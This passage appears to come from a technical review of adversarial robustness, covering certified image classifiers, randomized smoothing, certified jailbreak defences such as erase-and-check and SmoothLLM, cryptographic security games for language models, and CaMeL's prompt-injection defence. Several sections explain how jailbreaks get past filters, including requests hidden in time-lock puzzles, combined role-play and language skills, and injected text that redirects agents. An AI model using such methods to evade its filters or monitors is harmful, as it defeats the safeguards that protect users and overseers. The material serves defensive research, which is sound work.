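Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, track how each unit depends on the units before it. Additions and multiplications by fixed weights then cause no slack, so any slack comes from the ReLUs. If a ReLU's input is always positive or always negative, its output is an exact linear function of the input. If the input ranges from a negative number *l* to a positive number *u*, Wong and Kolter replace the ReLU's bent graph with the triangle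 that encloses it. They call the enlarged set of possible outputs a convex outer bound. If no point in this set changes the label, no real alteration of the input does either.

Finding the worst point in the enlarged set is a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, but solving one for every image and every wrong label is too slow. Wong and Kolter instead use the dual, a companion problem in which every permitted solution gives a valid bound. One backward pass through a slightly modified network produces such a solution. For a unit that raises the margin, like *b*, this amounts to putting a line of slope $u/(u-l)$ under the ReLU.

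In the tiny network with a limit of 0.3, $x_1 - x_2$ ranges from −0.4 to 0.8 and the slope is 2/3. Therefore *b* is at least $\tfrac{2}{3}(x_1 - x_2)$, and

$$m \;\ge\; \tfrac{5}{3}x_1 + \tfrac{1}{3}x_2 - 0.5$$

The right-hand side is smallest, at about 0.03, when both pixels are at their darkest (0.3 and 0.1). This is just enough to certify the image.

| Allowed change per pixel | True lowest margin | Interval bound | Wong and Kolter's bound |
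|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.03 |

Wong and Kolter used their bound as the loss to train a network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, allowing an attacker to change each pixel by up to 0.1. A multi-step gradient attack caused errors on 4.11% of test digits, and the bound proved that no allowed attack could cause errors on more than 5.82%. The true worst-case error rate on those digits must lie between the two. For an ordinary network, the attack caused errors on 81.68% of digits, and the bound was 100%, which gives no guarantee.

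Training with tighter bounds often doesn't produce better networks. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) compares several kinds of bound by training the same MNIST network with each, using an allowed change of 0.3. Interval bounds led to a network with 86.8% of digits certified. Wong and Kolter's relaxation led to 69.8%, although it is much tighter than interval bounds when applied to an ordinary network.

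Jovanović and colleagues prove that if training always found the best parameters, a strictly tighter bound could never do worse. Any disadvantage of tighter bounds must therefore come from the optimisation. They found that some tight bounds jump when the network's weights change slightly, and gradients carry no information about the bound's value beyond the jump. Others are very sensitive to the weights, which makes the loss surface irregular. Interval bounds are looser but have neither problem, so gradient descent can lower them steadily, and they may end up lower than a tight bound would.

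### What certified networks achieve

An exact check has to consider both cases for each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative, so the number of combinations can double with every such unit. Modern verifiers combine fast bounds with this case-splitting and stop at a time limit. In the tiny network, a single split into $x_1 \ge x_2$ and $x_1 < x_2$ recovers the true lowest margin of 0.1.

Because such verifiers can run after training, the newest methods no longer minimise a true upper bound. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, describe the leading training losses as unsound approximations of the worst case. One of them, MTL-IBP, is a weighted average:

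$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{attack}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{interval}}$$

The first term is the adversarial training loss and the second is the interval bound. If α is 0.01 and the total is 0.05, the interval bound could be as high as 5, but it guarantees something about the failure rate only when it is below 0.693. A low training loss therefore proves very little for these methods, and the proof has to come from the verifier. When Melis and colleagues lowered α in their own variant, accuracy under attack kept rising, while certified accuracy rose at first and then collapsed.

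The AD-CERT method trains a network to imitate an adversarially trained "teacher" under attack while also keeping the network's interval bounds low. The table gives its CIFAR-10 results for changes of up to 8 per pixel. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a verifier proves that the network gives the correct label under every allowed change. AutoAttack is a standard collection of strong attacks.

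| Network | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | About 0% |
| AD-CERT | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| SortNet | 54.84% | Not given | 40.39% |

SortNet has the highest certified accuracy in the comparison. Its architecture prevents the outputs from moving further than the input does, so a large enough margin between the top two outputs is itself a certificate.

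The teacher's figure is about 0% because the verifier could not settle any of the first 10 images within 1,000 seconds each. It does not mean that attacks exist on every image. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) reports a similar result for an adversarially trained network that scored 41.62% under AutoAttack. With up to 600 seconds per image, a verifier certified none of the first 500. The true robust accuracy of such a network could be anywhere from 0% to about 42%. For the AD-CERT network, that range is less than one percentage point wide, but accuracy on unattacked images is 20 points lower.

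Adversarial training can do better than 42% on this benchmark, because the networks here are small, with seven layers. A larger network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 reached 46% under their strongest attack. Certified training has more trouble with larger images and more labels. De Palma reached a certified accuracy of 14.12% on ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, with 1,000 possible labels and changes of at most 1 per pixel.

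A certificate covers every attack within the pixel limit, including those a search would miss, but it does not guarantee performance on new photographs or against attacks outside the limit. A developer can estimate performance on new photographs by certifying a random test set, and with 10,000 images the sampling error is about one percentage point. Attacks outside the pixel limit are a bigger problem. Wong and Kolter mention an attack in which specially made glasses fooled a face-recognition system, and their certificate does not cover attacks of that kind.

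### Randomized smoothing

The methods so far follow an alteration through every layer of the network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, treat the network as a black box and build a new classifier around it. The new classifier makes many copies of an image, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy, and returns the label that the original network gives most often.

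Suppose a noisy copy of some photograph gets the label "cat" with probability *p*. An attacker who alters the photograph shifts the centre of the cloud of noisy copies. The old and new clouds overlap, so a small shift can change the share of "cat" labels only so much. The worst possible arrangement is a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, with "cat" on the side that the cloud is leaving. After a shift of length *r*, the probability of "cat" is then

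$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. "Cat" keeps its majority as long as *r* is smaller than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is 2.33 and the certified radius *R* is about 1.16. After a shift of length 1, the classifier would still label at least 63% of the noisy copies "cat".

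The radius measures straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Changing all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 photograph by 8 on the scale of 255 gives a distance of 1.74, so a radius of 1.16 doesn't cover every change that the usual pixel limit allows. It covers changing every number by up to 5, or turning a single colour value from zero to full brightness, which the pixel limit forbids.

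The exact value of *p* is unknown, so the method estimates a lower confidence bound from samples. If 688 noisy copies all get the label "cat", the developer can state that *p* is at least 0.99 with an error probability of 0.1%, because if *p* were smaller, all 688 copies would get that label less than once in a thousand times. The error probability is the chance that an unlucky draw of noise makes the bound too high, not the chance that an attack succeeds. If the bound is correct, no alteration shorter than *R* can change the majority label, however the attacker chooses it.

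The error probability applies to each image separately, so a developer who certifies 10,000 images at 0.1% should expect up to 10 invalid certificates. The certificate also refers to the exact majority over all possible noise, but a deployed system estimates that majority from a finite number of noisy copies and will sometimes return a different label. The system must also run the network many times for every prediction, which Jovanović and colleagues consider unsuitable for some applications.

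With smoothing, good average performance does imply good worst-case performance. Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on random noise gave almost no protection, but their network classified each image only once. Smoothing's guarantee comes from the vote over many noisy copies of the image. A low training loss on noisy images helps by making *p* high, but an image has no certificate until someone estimates *p* for it.

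### Certificates for text

Certificates for text need a restriction on the attacker other than a pixel limit. Erase-and-check assumes the attacker takes a harmful request and adds a limited number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. In the simplest version, the attacker adds at most *d* tokens at the end. The defence erases the last token, then the last two, and so on up to *d*. A safety filter checks the full prompt and every shortened one, and the defence rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them as harmful.

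The guarantee holds because, if the attacker added *d* tokens or fewer, one of the shortened prompts is the original request. A filter that catches 95% of plain harmful requests will therefore catch at least 95% of the same requests with any such ending, no matter how the attacker found it. Testing the filter on plain harmful requests is thus enough to bound its worst-case accuracy against these attacks.

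The guarantee depends on the attacker only adding tokens. If the attacker rewords the request, erasing tokens can't recover the original, and the guarantee doesn't apply. The filter can allow for tokens added anywhere in the prompt, but this takes a lot of computation. For a 50-token prompt with up to three insertions, it has to check 20,876 versions. More checks also make the filter more likely to reject a harmless prompt.

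*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) adapts randomized smoothing to prompts. The jailbreaks studied in the paper often stop working when a few characters change, so the defence makes several copies of a prompt, changes some characters at random in each, and collects the model's responses. A judge decides which responses are jailbroken, and the defence returns a response that agrees with the majority.

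Unlike the certificate for images, SmoothLLM's certificate depends on an assumption about the attack. The attacker's suffix has to be "k-unstable", meaning that it always fails once *k* or more of its characters have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this on two language models with 7 billion parameters. For the suffix search of Zou and colleagues against Llama 2, they fitted the attack success rate after *k* changes with the curve

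$$0.292\,e^{-0.376k} + 0.013$$

The rate falls to 4.4% after six changes, but on this curve it never drops below 1.3%. The paper therefore proposes the weaker assumption that a suffix is (*k*, ε)-unstable, meaning that it succeeds with probability at most ε when at least *k* of its characters have changed. The original assumption is the special case in which ε is zero.

In the worked example, the prompt has 240 characters, 100 of which belong to the attacker's suffix, and SmoothLLM changes 24 characters at random in each copy. With *k* = 6, the chance that at least six changes land in the suffix is 97.8%. With ε = 0.05, a single copy is therefore safe with probability at least 0.95 × 0.978, or about 93%. With ten copies, the probability that at least half are safe exceeds 99.99%.

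This figure is only as reliable as the estimate of ε, which Kumarappan and Mehrotra take from a fitted curve that describes an average over many attacks. This is a problem because the definition applies to each suffix separately. Suppose 5% of suffixes survived every change of characters and the other 95% survived none. The average success rate would be 5%, as the calculation assumes, but the defence would fail every time against that 5% of suffixes.

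Rewording causes a larger failure because PAIR's prompts work through their meaning, which usually survives a few wrong letters. Kumarappan and Mehrotra found that as more characters changed, PAIR's success rate generally fell more slowly than the suffix search's and levelled off higher. If a reworded prompt still worked on 60% of the altered copies, SmoothLLM would stop it 37% of the time with ten copies but only about 3% of the time with 100, because most copies would be jailbroken and a larger vote follows the majority more reliably.

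Kumarappan and Mehrotra recommend measuring ε again for each kind of attack. They assume the attacker doesn't adapt the suffix to the random changes. An attacker who searched for suffixes that survive those changes could push the true ε above the measured one. The measured ε comes from the success rates of known attacks, so a better attack can only raise it, as with the adversarial training loss.

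## Formal security definitions for language models

Each certificate gives a guarantee for only one input, against a precisely defined set of alterations. Cryptographers make broader claims. They define a game between an attacker and a system, limit the attacker's resources, and try to prove that no attacker within those limits wins noticeably more often than it would by guessing.

In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) recall that early cryptographers relied on informal arguments and considered an algorithm secure until someone broke it. Formal definitions later gave cryptographers a way to measure security, and Villa and colleagues want the same for language models.

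### How cryptographers define security

A standard game for encryption has four steps:

1. The system picks a secret key at random.
2. The attacker chooses two messages of the same length.
3. The system flips a coin to pick one of the messages, encrypts it with the key and gives the attacker the result.
4. The attacker guesses which message it was and wins if the guess is right.

An attacker who guesses at random wins half the time, so the attacker's advantage is the probability of winning minus one half. An encryption scheme is secure if every efficient attacker has a negligible advantage. An attacker is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length, and an advantage is negligible if it eventually shrinks faster than one over every such power.

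The limit on running time is necessary because an attacker with unlimited time could try every key. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so an attacker who tried a trillion keys per second for a year would have about one chance in 10¹⁹ of finding the right one.

Nobody can test every attacker, so cryptographers use a kind of proof called a reduction. They show how to turn any successful attacker into a program that solves a well-studied mathematical problem, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number. If no efficient program solves that problem, no efficient attacker wins the game, even with a method nobody has thought of yet.

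A list of failed attacks supports a much narrower claim than a formal security proof does. If 500 known jailbreaks fail against a model, another may still work. Cryptography partly shares this weakness, since the belief that factoring is hard also rests on many failed attempts to find a fast method. But factoring is a single, precisely stated problem that mathematicians have studied for a long time. A language model changes whenever its developer retrains it, so failed attacks on the old version are weaker evidence about the new one.

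The encryption game hides only the key from the attacker. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle, which the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in 1883. The principle is that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except the key, because designs leak and a key is much easier to replace than a design.

A language model has no equivalent of a cryptographic key. A developer can keep the model's parameters secret, but if they leak, the only replacement is a new model. Rando and colleagues observe that companies increasingly rely on complex defences and on secrecy about how those defences work. They accept that this has protected users from harmful content, but argue that it prevents rigorous and reproducible tests, and that keeping researchers from examining a system has led to serious security breaches.

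### A jailbreak game

A simple game for jailbreaks could look like this:

1. The developer trains a model and publishes its design, including any filters.
2. The attacker studies the model, using at most a fixed amount of computing time and a fixed number of queries.
3. The attacker submits a prompt *x* from a set *X* of allowed prompts.
4. The model samples a response *y*.
5. The attacker wins if *H*(*x*, *y*) = 1, where *H* is a rule that returns 1 for harmful responses and 0 for all others.

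The model is secure if every attacker within the limits satisfies

$$\Pr[H(x,y)=1] \le \varepsilon$$

Adversarial training uses only one of these attackers. The claim about all of them has no exact meaning until someone specifies *H*, *X* and how much legitimate use the model must still allow.

| Part of the game | Encryption | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| How the attacker wins | Guessing a coin flip | Getting a harmful response, with no agreed rule for harm |
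| Allowed inputs | Two messages of equal length | Usually any text |
| What honest users need | Decryption returns the original message | Useful answers to an open-ended range of requests |
| Reason to think every attacker fails | A reduction to a hard problem | No general proof |

The rule *H* is hard to write because people disagree about harm and can't always recognise it. Rando and colleagues note that non-experts struggle to tell whether dangerous instructions would work. A rule that scores one response at a time also misses an attacker who splits a harmful request into harmless questions and combines the answers. Counting all harmful text as a successful attack would include cases where someone pastes in such text and asks the model to repeat it, which reveals no new weakness.

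In practice, a judge model usually stands in for *H*. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same paper, describes an extreme case in which a defence runs the same judge internally and rejects every response that it flags. No attacker could then win, so ε would be zero, but the model could still produce any harmful response that the judge fails to recognise.

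Choosing *X* is difficult because any limit that makes a proof easier also excludes some real attacks. Rando and colleagues mention two possible limits, allowing the attacker to add only a fixed-length prefix or to make only limited changes to a sentence. Some researchers instead loosen the limits and let the attacker retrain the model or delete parts of it. This would make the game pointless for an image classifier, because the attacker could retrain it to give wrong labels.

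A model that refuses every request wins the jailbreak game with ε = 0 but is useless. Cryptographers therefore also require the system to do its job when it is not under attack, a requirement that Villa and colleagues call completeness. For a chat model, completeness could mean giving useful answers to at least 95% of ordinary requests, but someone then has to define "useful" and "ordinary".

Completeness can be harder to achieve than security. *Lecture 18* (Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes a 2020 defence by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues that lets a classifier abstain. In the notes' version, the defence considers all the classifiers in some class that fit the training data. If they all agree about a new input, it gives their shared answer, and otherwise it abstains. If the correct labelling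 belongs to the class, it is one of the classifiers that must agree, so the defence never gives a wrong answer, whatever input the attacker submits.

But the defence may abstain far too often. Suppose the class contains a classifier that labels every photograph "cat" and, for each possible photograph, another that labels only that one "dog". However many cat photographs are in the training data, each new photograph has a classifier that fits the data but labels it "dog", while the first classifier labels it "cat". The defence therefore abstains on every new photograph. The notes contain a short argument that abstentions are rare if the VC dimension is finite, but this class is a counterexample because its VC dimension is 1. The argument fails because it assumes that the pair of classifiers is chosen before the photograph, whereas the defence looks for a disagreeing pair after seeing it.

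Rando and colleagues argue that unclear definitions make defences harder to evaluate as well as to build. They find it unsurprising that the original evaluations of some defences overestimated robustness, because language models have no shared standard like the pixel limit for images. They write that newer models may be harder to attack in the average case, but that the worst case has barely improved.

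Rando and colleagues also discuss the opposing view that the field is finally tackling real security problems instead of artificial ones. That is a good reason to study attackers who can write anything, but the formal definitions are still missing. They see value in demonstrating attacks on loosely defined problems when the potential harm is clear, but for scientific progress they recommend smaller problems with formal definitions.

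### The AIOracle game

Villa and colleagues propose a single game for chatbots, classifiers and agents (programs that use a language model to take actions such as sending email). They call any such system an AIOracle. It has a learning phase, which turns data into a model over one or more rounds, and an inference phase, which turns a prompt and a context into a result. The context can include web pages or emails that the system reads, so prompt injections arrive through it. A rule φ checks the prompt, context and result, and returns "true" if the result is helpful and harmless.

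The game first specifies what the attacker may do, which can include seeing the finished model, sending it queries, changing the training data in certain rounds or supplying the context. After training, the attacker chooses a prompt and wins if φ returns "false" for the result. Another rule excludes trivial wins, such as training the model to say that elephants can fly and then asking it whether they can.

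Completeness is the probability *p* that φ returns "true" when nobody interferes with the system. The attacker's advantage is the increase in failures above that baseline:

$$\mathrm{Adv} = \Pr[\text{attacker wins}] - (1-p)$$

If a system fails 10% of the time without an attack and 25% of the time under attack, the advantage is 15 percentage points. If the failure rate without an attack is 1 − *p*, an advantage of at most ε limits the failure rate under attack to 1 − *p* + ε, so ε alone is a poor measure of safety.

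Completeness has to hold for any efficient method of choosing prompts without access to the trained model, including one that picks only harmless requests. A model that refuses everything fails every one of those requests, so *p* is zero and the baseline failure rate is 100%. No attacker can have a positive advantage, so the model counts as perfectly secure.

The same condition can make a dangerous model look secure. One efficient way to choose prompts is to submit a jailbreak that already works on many models. If it succeeds 60% of the time, *p* is at most 0.4. An attacker who succeeds 70% of the time would then have an advantage of only 10 percentage points, even though the model fails in most cases.

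Villa and colleagues split φ into separate conditions to control what agents may do. A "creative" AIOracle proposes a result, such as the code for a plan, and a "boring" one accepts or rejects it. They prove that the combination is complete and secure if both parts are. Engineers can then analyse the parts separately, but the boring AIOracle still needs its own proof of security, which is as hard to find as before if that AIOracle is a language model.

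Villa and colleagues use this framework to assess existing systems for agent permissions. One such system, Progent, lets the user's prompt change the agent's permissions, which could make them too broad. Villa and colleagues suggest that a boring AIOracle should check each proposed change.

### Confidentiality of training data

Villa and colleagues also examine a strict definition of confidentiality for training data. The attacker supplies all but one of the training examples, along with two candidates for the last one. The system picks a candidate by coin flip, trains a model on the completed set and shows the attacker the model. The attacker wins by identifying the chosen candidate.

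They find that a system that is secure in this game can't learn anything useful, and they illustrate this with a classifier that can't tell cats from dogs. If someone reverses the labels on 10,000 training photographs one at a time, each change can have only a negligible effect on a secure model. Ten thousand negligible effects add up to a negligible effect, so a model trained on the reversed labels would behave like the original, whereas a classifier that had learned from its labels would call every cat a dog.

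The conflict depends on how small the attacker's advantage must be. If the definition allows an attacker to guess correctly 50.005% of the time, 10,000 steps can add up to a complete reversal, and the argument no longer rules out an accurate classifier. The finding therefore rules out near-perfect secrecy for every training example, but not weaker forms of privacy.

Developers can remove confidential data before training, treat it differently during training, or use φ to forbid results that contain it. Each option requires them to identify the confidential data, and Villa and colleagues point out that this is another classification problem for an AI system.

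### The game of compositional skills

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills*, study attackers who disguise a harmful request by combining "skills" such as role-play, metaphor or a less common language. The attacker starts with an intent and chooses *k* skills to combine in a prompt. The model responds, and a filter uses both the prompt and the response to accept or reject the request. The attacker wins if the filter accepts it.

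The defender divides a limited budget *c* among pairs of an intent and a skill combination. One unit of effort on a pair lets the filter catch it every time, and half a unit lets the filter catch it half the time. The best-response attacker knows these rates and, for each intent, uses the combination that the filter is least likely to catch. Known jailbreak methods are weaker versions of this attacker. Some always use the same skill, and others search approximately for the least-defended combination by refining a prompt over repeated attempts.

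Suppose that effort on one combination doesn't help against any other. If *N* is the number of skill combinations and *p*(*i*) is the probability of intent *i*, the attacker's success rate when both sides play as well as possible is

$$J^* = 1 - \frac{c}{N}\max_i p(i)$$

The defender has to protect all *N* combinations equally, because the attacker would exploit any with less protection. Spending the whole budget on the most likely intent stops the most attacks.

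If the attacker uses one of 20 skills at a time and has one of ten equally likely intents, a defender with a budget of 10 can filter out 5% of attacks. If the attacker combines three skills, there are 1,140 combinations, and the filter catches fewer than 0.1% of attacks. The defender would need 57 times the budget to catch 5% again.

This advantage depends heavily on the assumption that protection against one combination doesn't carry over to others. Wu and colleagues include a more general formula that allows carry-over. If protection carried over fully, one unit of effort per intent would be enough, and the same budget of 10 would stop every attack. The formula can't determine which case is closer to reality, because that depends on how well training against some attacks protects a model against others.

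The payoff does not penalize rejecting harmless requests, so a filter that rejected everything would win. Wu and colleagues use the budget to rule out this filter, and they say the budget also represents the trade-off between safety and usefulness. They also make the pessimistic assumption that every response that gets past the filter is a full success. In a more realistic version of the game, responses become less useful to the attacker as the number of combined skills grows.

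Wu and colleagues propose a defence that misleads the attacker by appearing to comply with some harmful requests while returning harmless, uninformative answers. The attacker takes this for a weak point and keeps using the same combination, so the defender can concentrate its effort there. In the example, the budget of 10 would then be enough to stop every attack. The guarantee holds only if the attacker believes the false signal. An attacker who knows about the defence, as Kerckhoffs's principle assumes, could check whether the answers are useful and try something else.

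### Limits on filtering prompts

Many developers protect a model with a filter, which is a smaller, faster model that blocks dangerous prompts before they reach the main one. Ball, Gluch, Goldwasser and colleagues prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) that for some models no such filter can work.

The theorem assumes that the filter runs much faster than the model. Otherwise the developer could use the filter in place of the model, and would then have to make the filter itself safe. The filter must also accept innocent prompts, and these must be varied enough to contain a lot of randomness. Finally, the proof requires time-lock puzzles, which anyone can create quickly but which take a set number of computing steps to open. These steps must run one after another, so a filter can't open a puzzle faster by performing many checks in parallel.

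One such puzzle uses repeated squaring. A computer squares a number, keeps the remainder after dividing by *n*, and repeats this *t* times. The puzzle's maker can take a shortcut because they know the two prime factors of *n*. With *n* = 77 and a starting value of 2, ten squarings give 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can work out that two squarings give the same answer. For very large *n*, cryptographers conjecture that there is no shortcut for anyone who doesn't know the factors.

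In the proof, the attacker encodes a harmful request in a puzzle that looks like a string of random numbers. A program that writes innocent prompts normally uses random numbers to choose its words, and the attacker gives it the puzzle in place of those numbers. The resulting prompt reads like any other innocent prompt. The model recovers the numbers from the words, solves the puzzle and answers the hidden request. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle and can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one. If it blocks such prompts, it must block innocent ones about as often.

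The model in this proof is built to look for puzzles and open them. The theorem shows that every honest model has a malicious counterpart that answers nearly all innocent prompts in the same way but also follows hidden requests. Tests with ordinary prompts would therefore reveal almost no difference between the two. Marinov and Fitzgerald stress that the theorem does not show that any given deployed model is vulnerable to jailbreaks.

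Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) concludes that there will always be a way through any filter-based protection. That conclusion is broader than the theorem, which rules out a fast filter that makes every untrusted model safe without access to the model's internals. A filter could still work if it is as powerful as the model or can examine the model's internals. A fast filter might also be enough for a particular model that does not decode hidden requests.

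Ball and colleagues concede that their model may be contrived, but they argue that flaws that look artificial in theory often turn up in practice. They cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain, which exploited a weakness that people had considered theoretical. Quanta Magazine describes a later experiment in which researchers hid harmful requests in a simple code. The filters for Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok could not decode the requests, but the models could, and they answered them. The gap in ability between filter and model is therefore a practical problem, although a slightly stronger filter could break a simple code.

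Two variants of the theorem cover every filter that runs in polynomial time, even one slower than the model. They require closer cooperation between the model and the attacker, through either a shared secret key or the model's public key.

Ball and colleagues also prove a theorem about filters that check the model's responses. Such a filter is easy to build if harmful text is easy to recognise, so the theorem concerns harm that neither the filter nor the model can detect. Their example of harm that is hard to judge is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. The proof changes both the model and the standard of harm, so that responses contain a hidden message that only the new standard can detect. Villa and colleagues object that this contradicts their notion of completeness, since the modified system produces harmful results even for innocent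 prompts.

### Enforcing security outside the model

Some security properties don't require a definition of harmful text. Rando and colleagues point out that a prompt injection often has a clear goal, such as making an agent send an email without permission, so a test can check directly whether the attack succeeded. Ordinary software can also block such an action, regardless of what the language model was trained to do.

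CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), takes this approach. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. A "privileged" language model receives the user's request, which CaMeL treats as trusted, and writes a plan as a short program. A separate "quarantined" model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted material, but can't use any tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and calls the tools.

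Suppose the user asks the agent to find Bob's email address in a message channel and send him the time of a meeting. The plan is to read the messages, extract the address and send Bob the time. An attacker who posts in the channel may take complete control of the quarantined model, but that model can only return a value for the address, so it can't add a step to the plan, such as deleting files.

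The attacker can still replace Bob's address with another one, so the interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks a security policy before every tool call. A policy that forbids sending messages to addresses from untrusted sources would block the attack.

This guarantee doesn't depend on training. Even if the attacker chose every output of the quarantined model, the plan would stay the same and the policies would still apply. Developers therefore need a correct interpreter and policies that cover every dangerous action, but they don't need to find the worst possible injection.

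According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all prompt injections in AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for testing agents, and completes a comparable share of the tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL loses comparatively little usefulness and is much more secure than three other defences, including one that limits which tools the agent can use. AgentDojo tests only a list of attacks, so the evidence for the general security claim comes from CaMeL's design.

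The example with Bob's address shows one way the policy makes the system less useful. Bob's real address also comes from the message channel, so the policy that blocks the attacker's address blocks his too. The interpreter tracks only where the address came from, not whether it is right. A looser policy would let the message through but would also let the attacker redirect it.

CaMeL also checks each tool call separately as the plan runs. Nikolaou and colleagues note that it can't naturally express a rule about the whole plan, such as "every open security ticket must eventually be closed". A forbidden action near the end of a plan may also stop the task after the agent has done most of the work. Their extension, CaMeLoT, checks the plan before it runs. It turns the program into a diagram of all the paths the plan could take and looks for any that break a rule. If it finds one, it sends that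 path back to the privileged model, which tries to repair the plan.

To keep the diagram finite, CaMeLoT treats every loop as if it could stop or continue after any pass. The diagram may then include paths that the real program would never take, so CaMeLoT sometimes rejects a safe plan, just as a loose certificate can fail to certify a robust model. But the number of times a loop runs can't cause CaMeLoT to miss a violation.

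CaMeL protects an agent's actions and the movement of data, but it doesn't check whether what the agent reads is true. If a web page contains false claims, the quarantined model may repeat them in a summary without breaking any policy. CaMeL also treats the user as trusted, so it doesn't protect against a user who asks for harmful text.

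## Training runs on image classifiers

For image classifiers, a limit on how much each pixel can change defines precisely what an attacker may do. Researchers can therefore train a network, record how well it does against the training attack, and then test it with a much stronger attack under the same limit. In some of these experiments, the network steadily improved against the training attack while its robustness to the stronger one collapsed. In others, performance against the training attack was a good indicator of robustness.

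### Single-step and multi-step attacks

The cheapest training attack is the one-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues, known as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes the gradient once and changes every pixel value by the full limit ε in the direction that raises the loss:

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

Changing each pixel by the full limit, in the direction that the gradient shows will raise the loss, is the best possible attack if the gradient is the same everywhere within the limit. Suppose an image has two pixels, and raising the first by 1 adds 0.02 to the loss while raising the second by 1 subtracts 0.05. With a limit of 8, the attack brightens the first pixel by 8 and darkens the second by 8. This adds 8 × (0.02 + 0.05) = 0.56 to the loss, and no allowed change can add more. But if the gradient changes direction within the limit,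 another allowed change may raise the loss more.

The multi-step attack of Mądry and colleagues is called projected gradient descent (PGD). Each step uses a new gradient:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\big(\delta_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta L(\theta,x+\delta_t,y))\big)$$

Here α is the step size, and "clip" pulls back any change that goes over the limit. Researchers usually run PGD from several random starting points and keep the most damaging result.

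PGD is slow because every step needs another gradient. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) reports that training the same type of network on CIFAR-10 took 69 minutes with seven-step PGD and 12 minutes with a single-step attack. This difference is a strong incentive to make single-step training work.

### Training that weakens its own attack

In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) examined an Inception v3 network that had been adversarially trained on ImageNet photographs with a single-step attack. The attack, a variant of FGSM, moved each image towards the label to which the network gave the lowest probability, and could change each pixel value by up to 16.

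"Ensemble Adversarial Training: Attacks and Defenses" shows that single-step adversarial training can reach a low loss through gradient masking. The loss becomes so sharply curved around each image that following a single gradient no longer leads to the changes that still fool the classifier.

The error rates below show how far this had progressed in the trained network. The random-start attack takes a small random step before its single gradient step.

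| Attack | Error of an ordinary network | Error of the adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| Single step (the training attack) | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Two steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| Random start, then a single step | 80.0% | 64.8% |

The attack used in training raised the trained network's error rate by less than five percentage points, but most of the failures returned when the attack started from a random point near the image. This random-start attack also caused more errors than an attack with two gradient steps, although it computes only one gradient. Close to an image, the trained network's gradient was a worse direction than a random one for finding inputs that the network misclassifies.

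Tramèr and colleagues also found that the single-step attack reached on average 19% of the loss found by an iterative attack on the ordinary network, but only 7% on the adversarially trained network. The trained network's gradients were also less useful for attacking other models. An undefended Inception v4 network mislabelled 39.2% of images altered with the ordinary network's gradients, but only 31.1% of those altered with the trained network's. Adversarial training had therefore weakened the attack itself, in addition to any real resistance it produced.

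Their remedy, ensemble adversarial training, also trains the network on alterations computed on other, fixed networks. The network can't weaken these alterations, because they don't depend on its parameters. The next table compares the original network with one that also trained on alterations from three fixed networks. The last column gives the worst result from 20 attacks computed on networks that neither network had trained against.

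| Training | Error under the single-step attack | Highest error under transferred attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Single-step attack on itself | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| The same, plus three fixed networks | 43.3% | 33.4% |

The network that did much worse against the single-step attack (middle column) was more robust against transferred attacks. It did worse partly because it was trained on fewer examples of the single-step attack, but a developer who ranked the two networks by that column would have picked the wrong one for defending against transferred attacks. Neither network withstood attackers with full access, for whom the random-start attack still worked about as well as before.

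### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues tried single-step training again in 2020 and found that small changes to the training attack determined whether the network became robust. On CIFAR-10, they let attacks alter each pixel by up to 8 and tested each network with 50 steps of PGD from 10 random starting points.

| Training attack | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
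| One step of 8 from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
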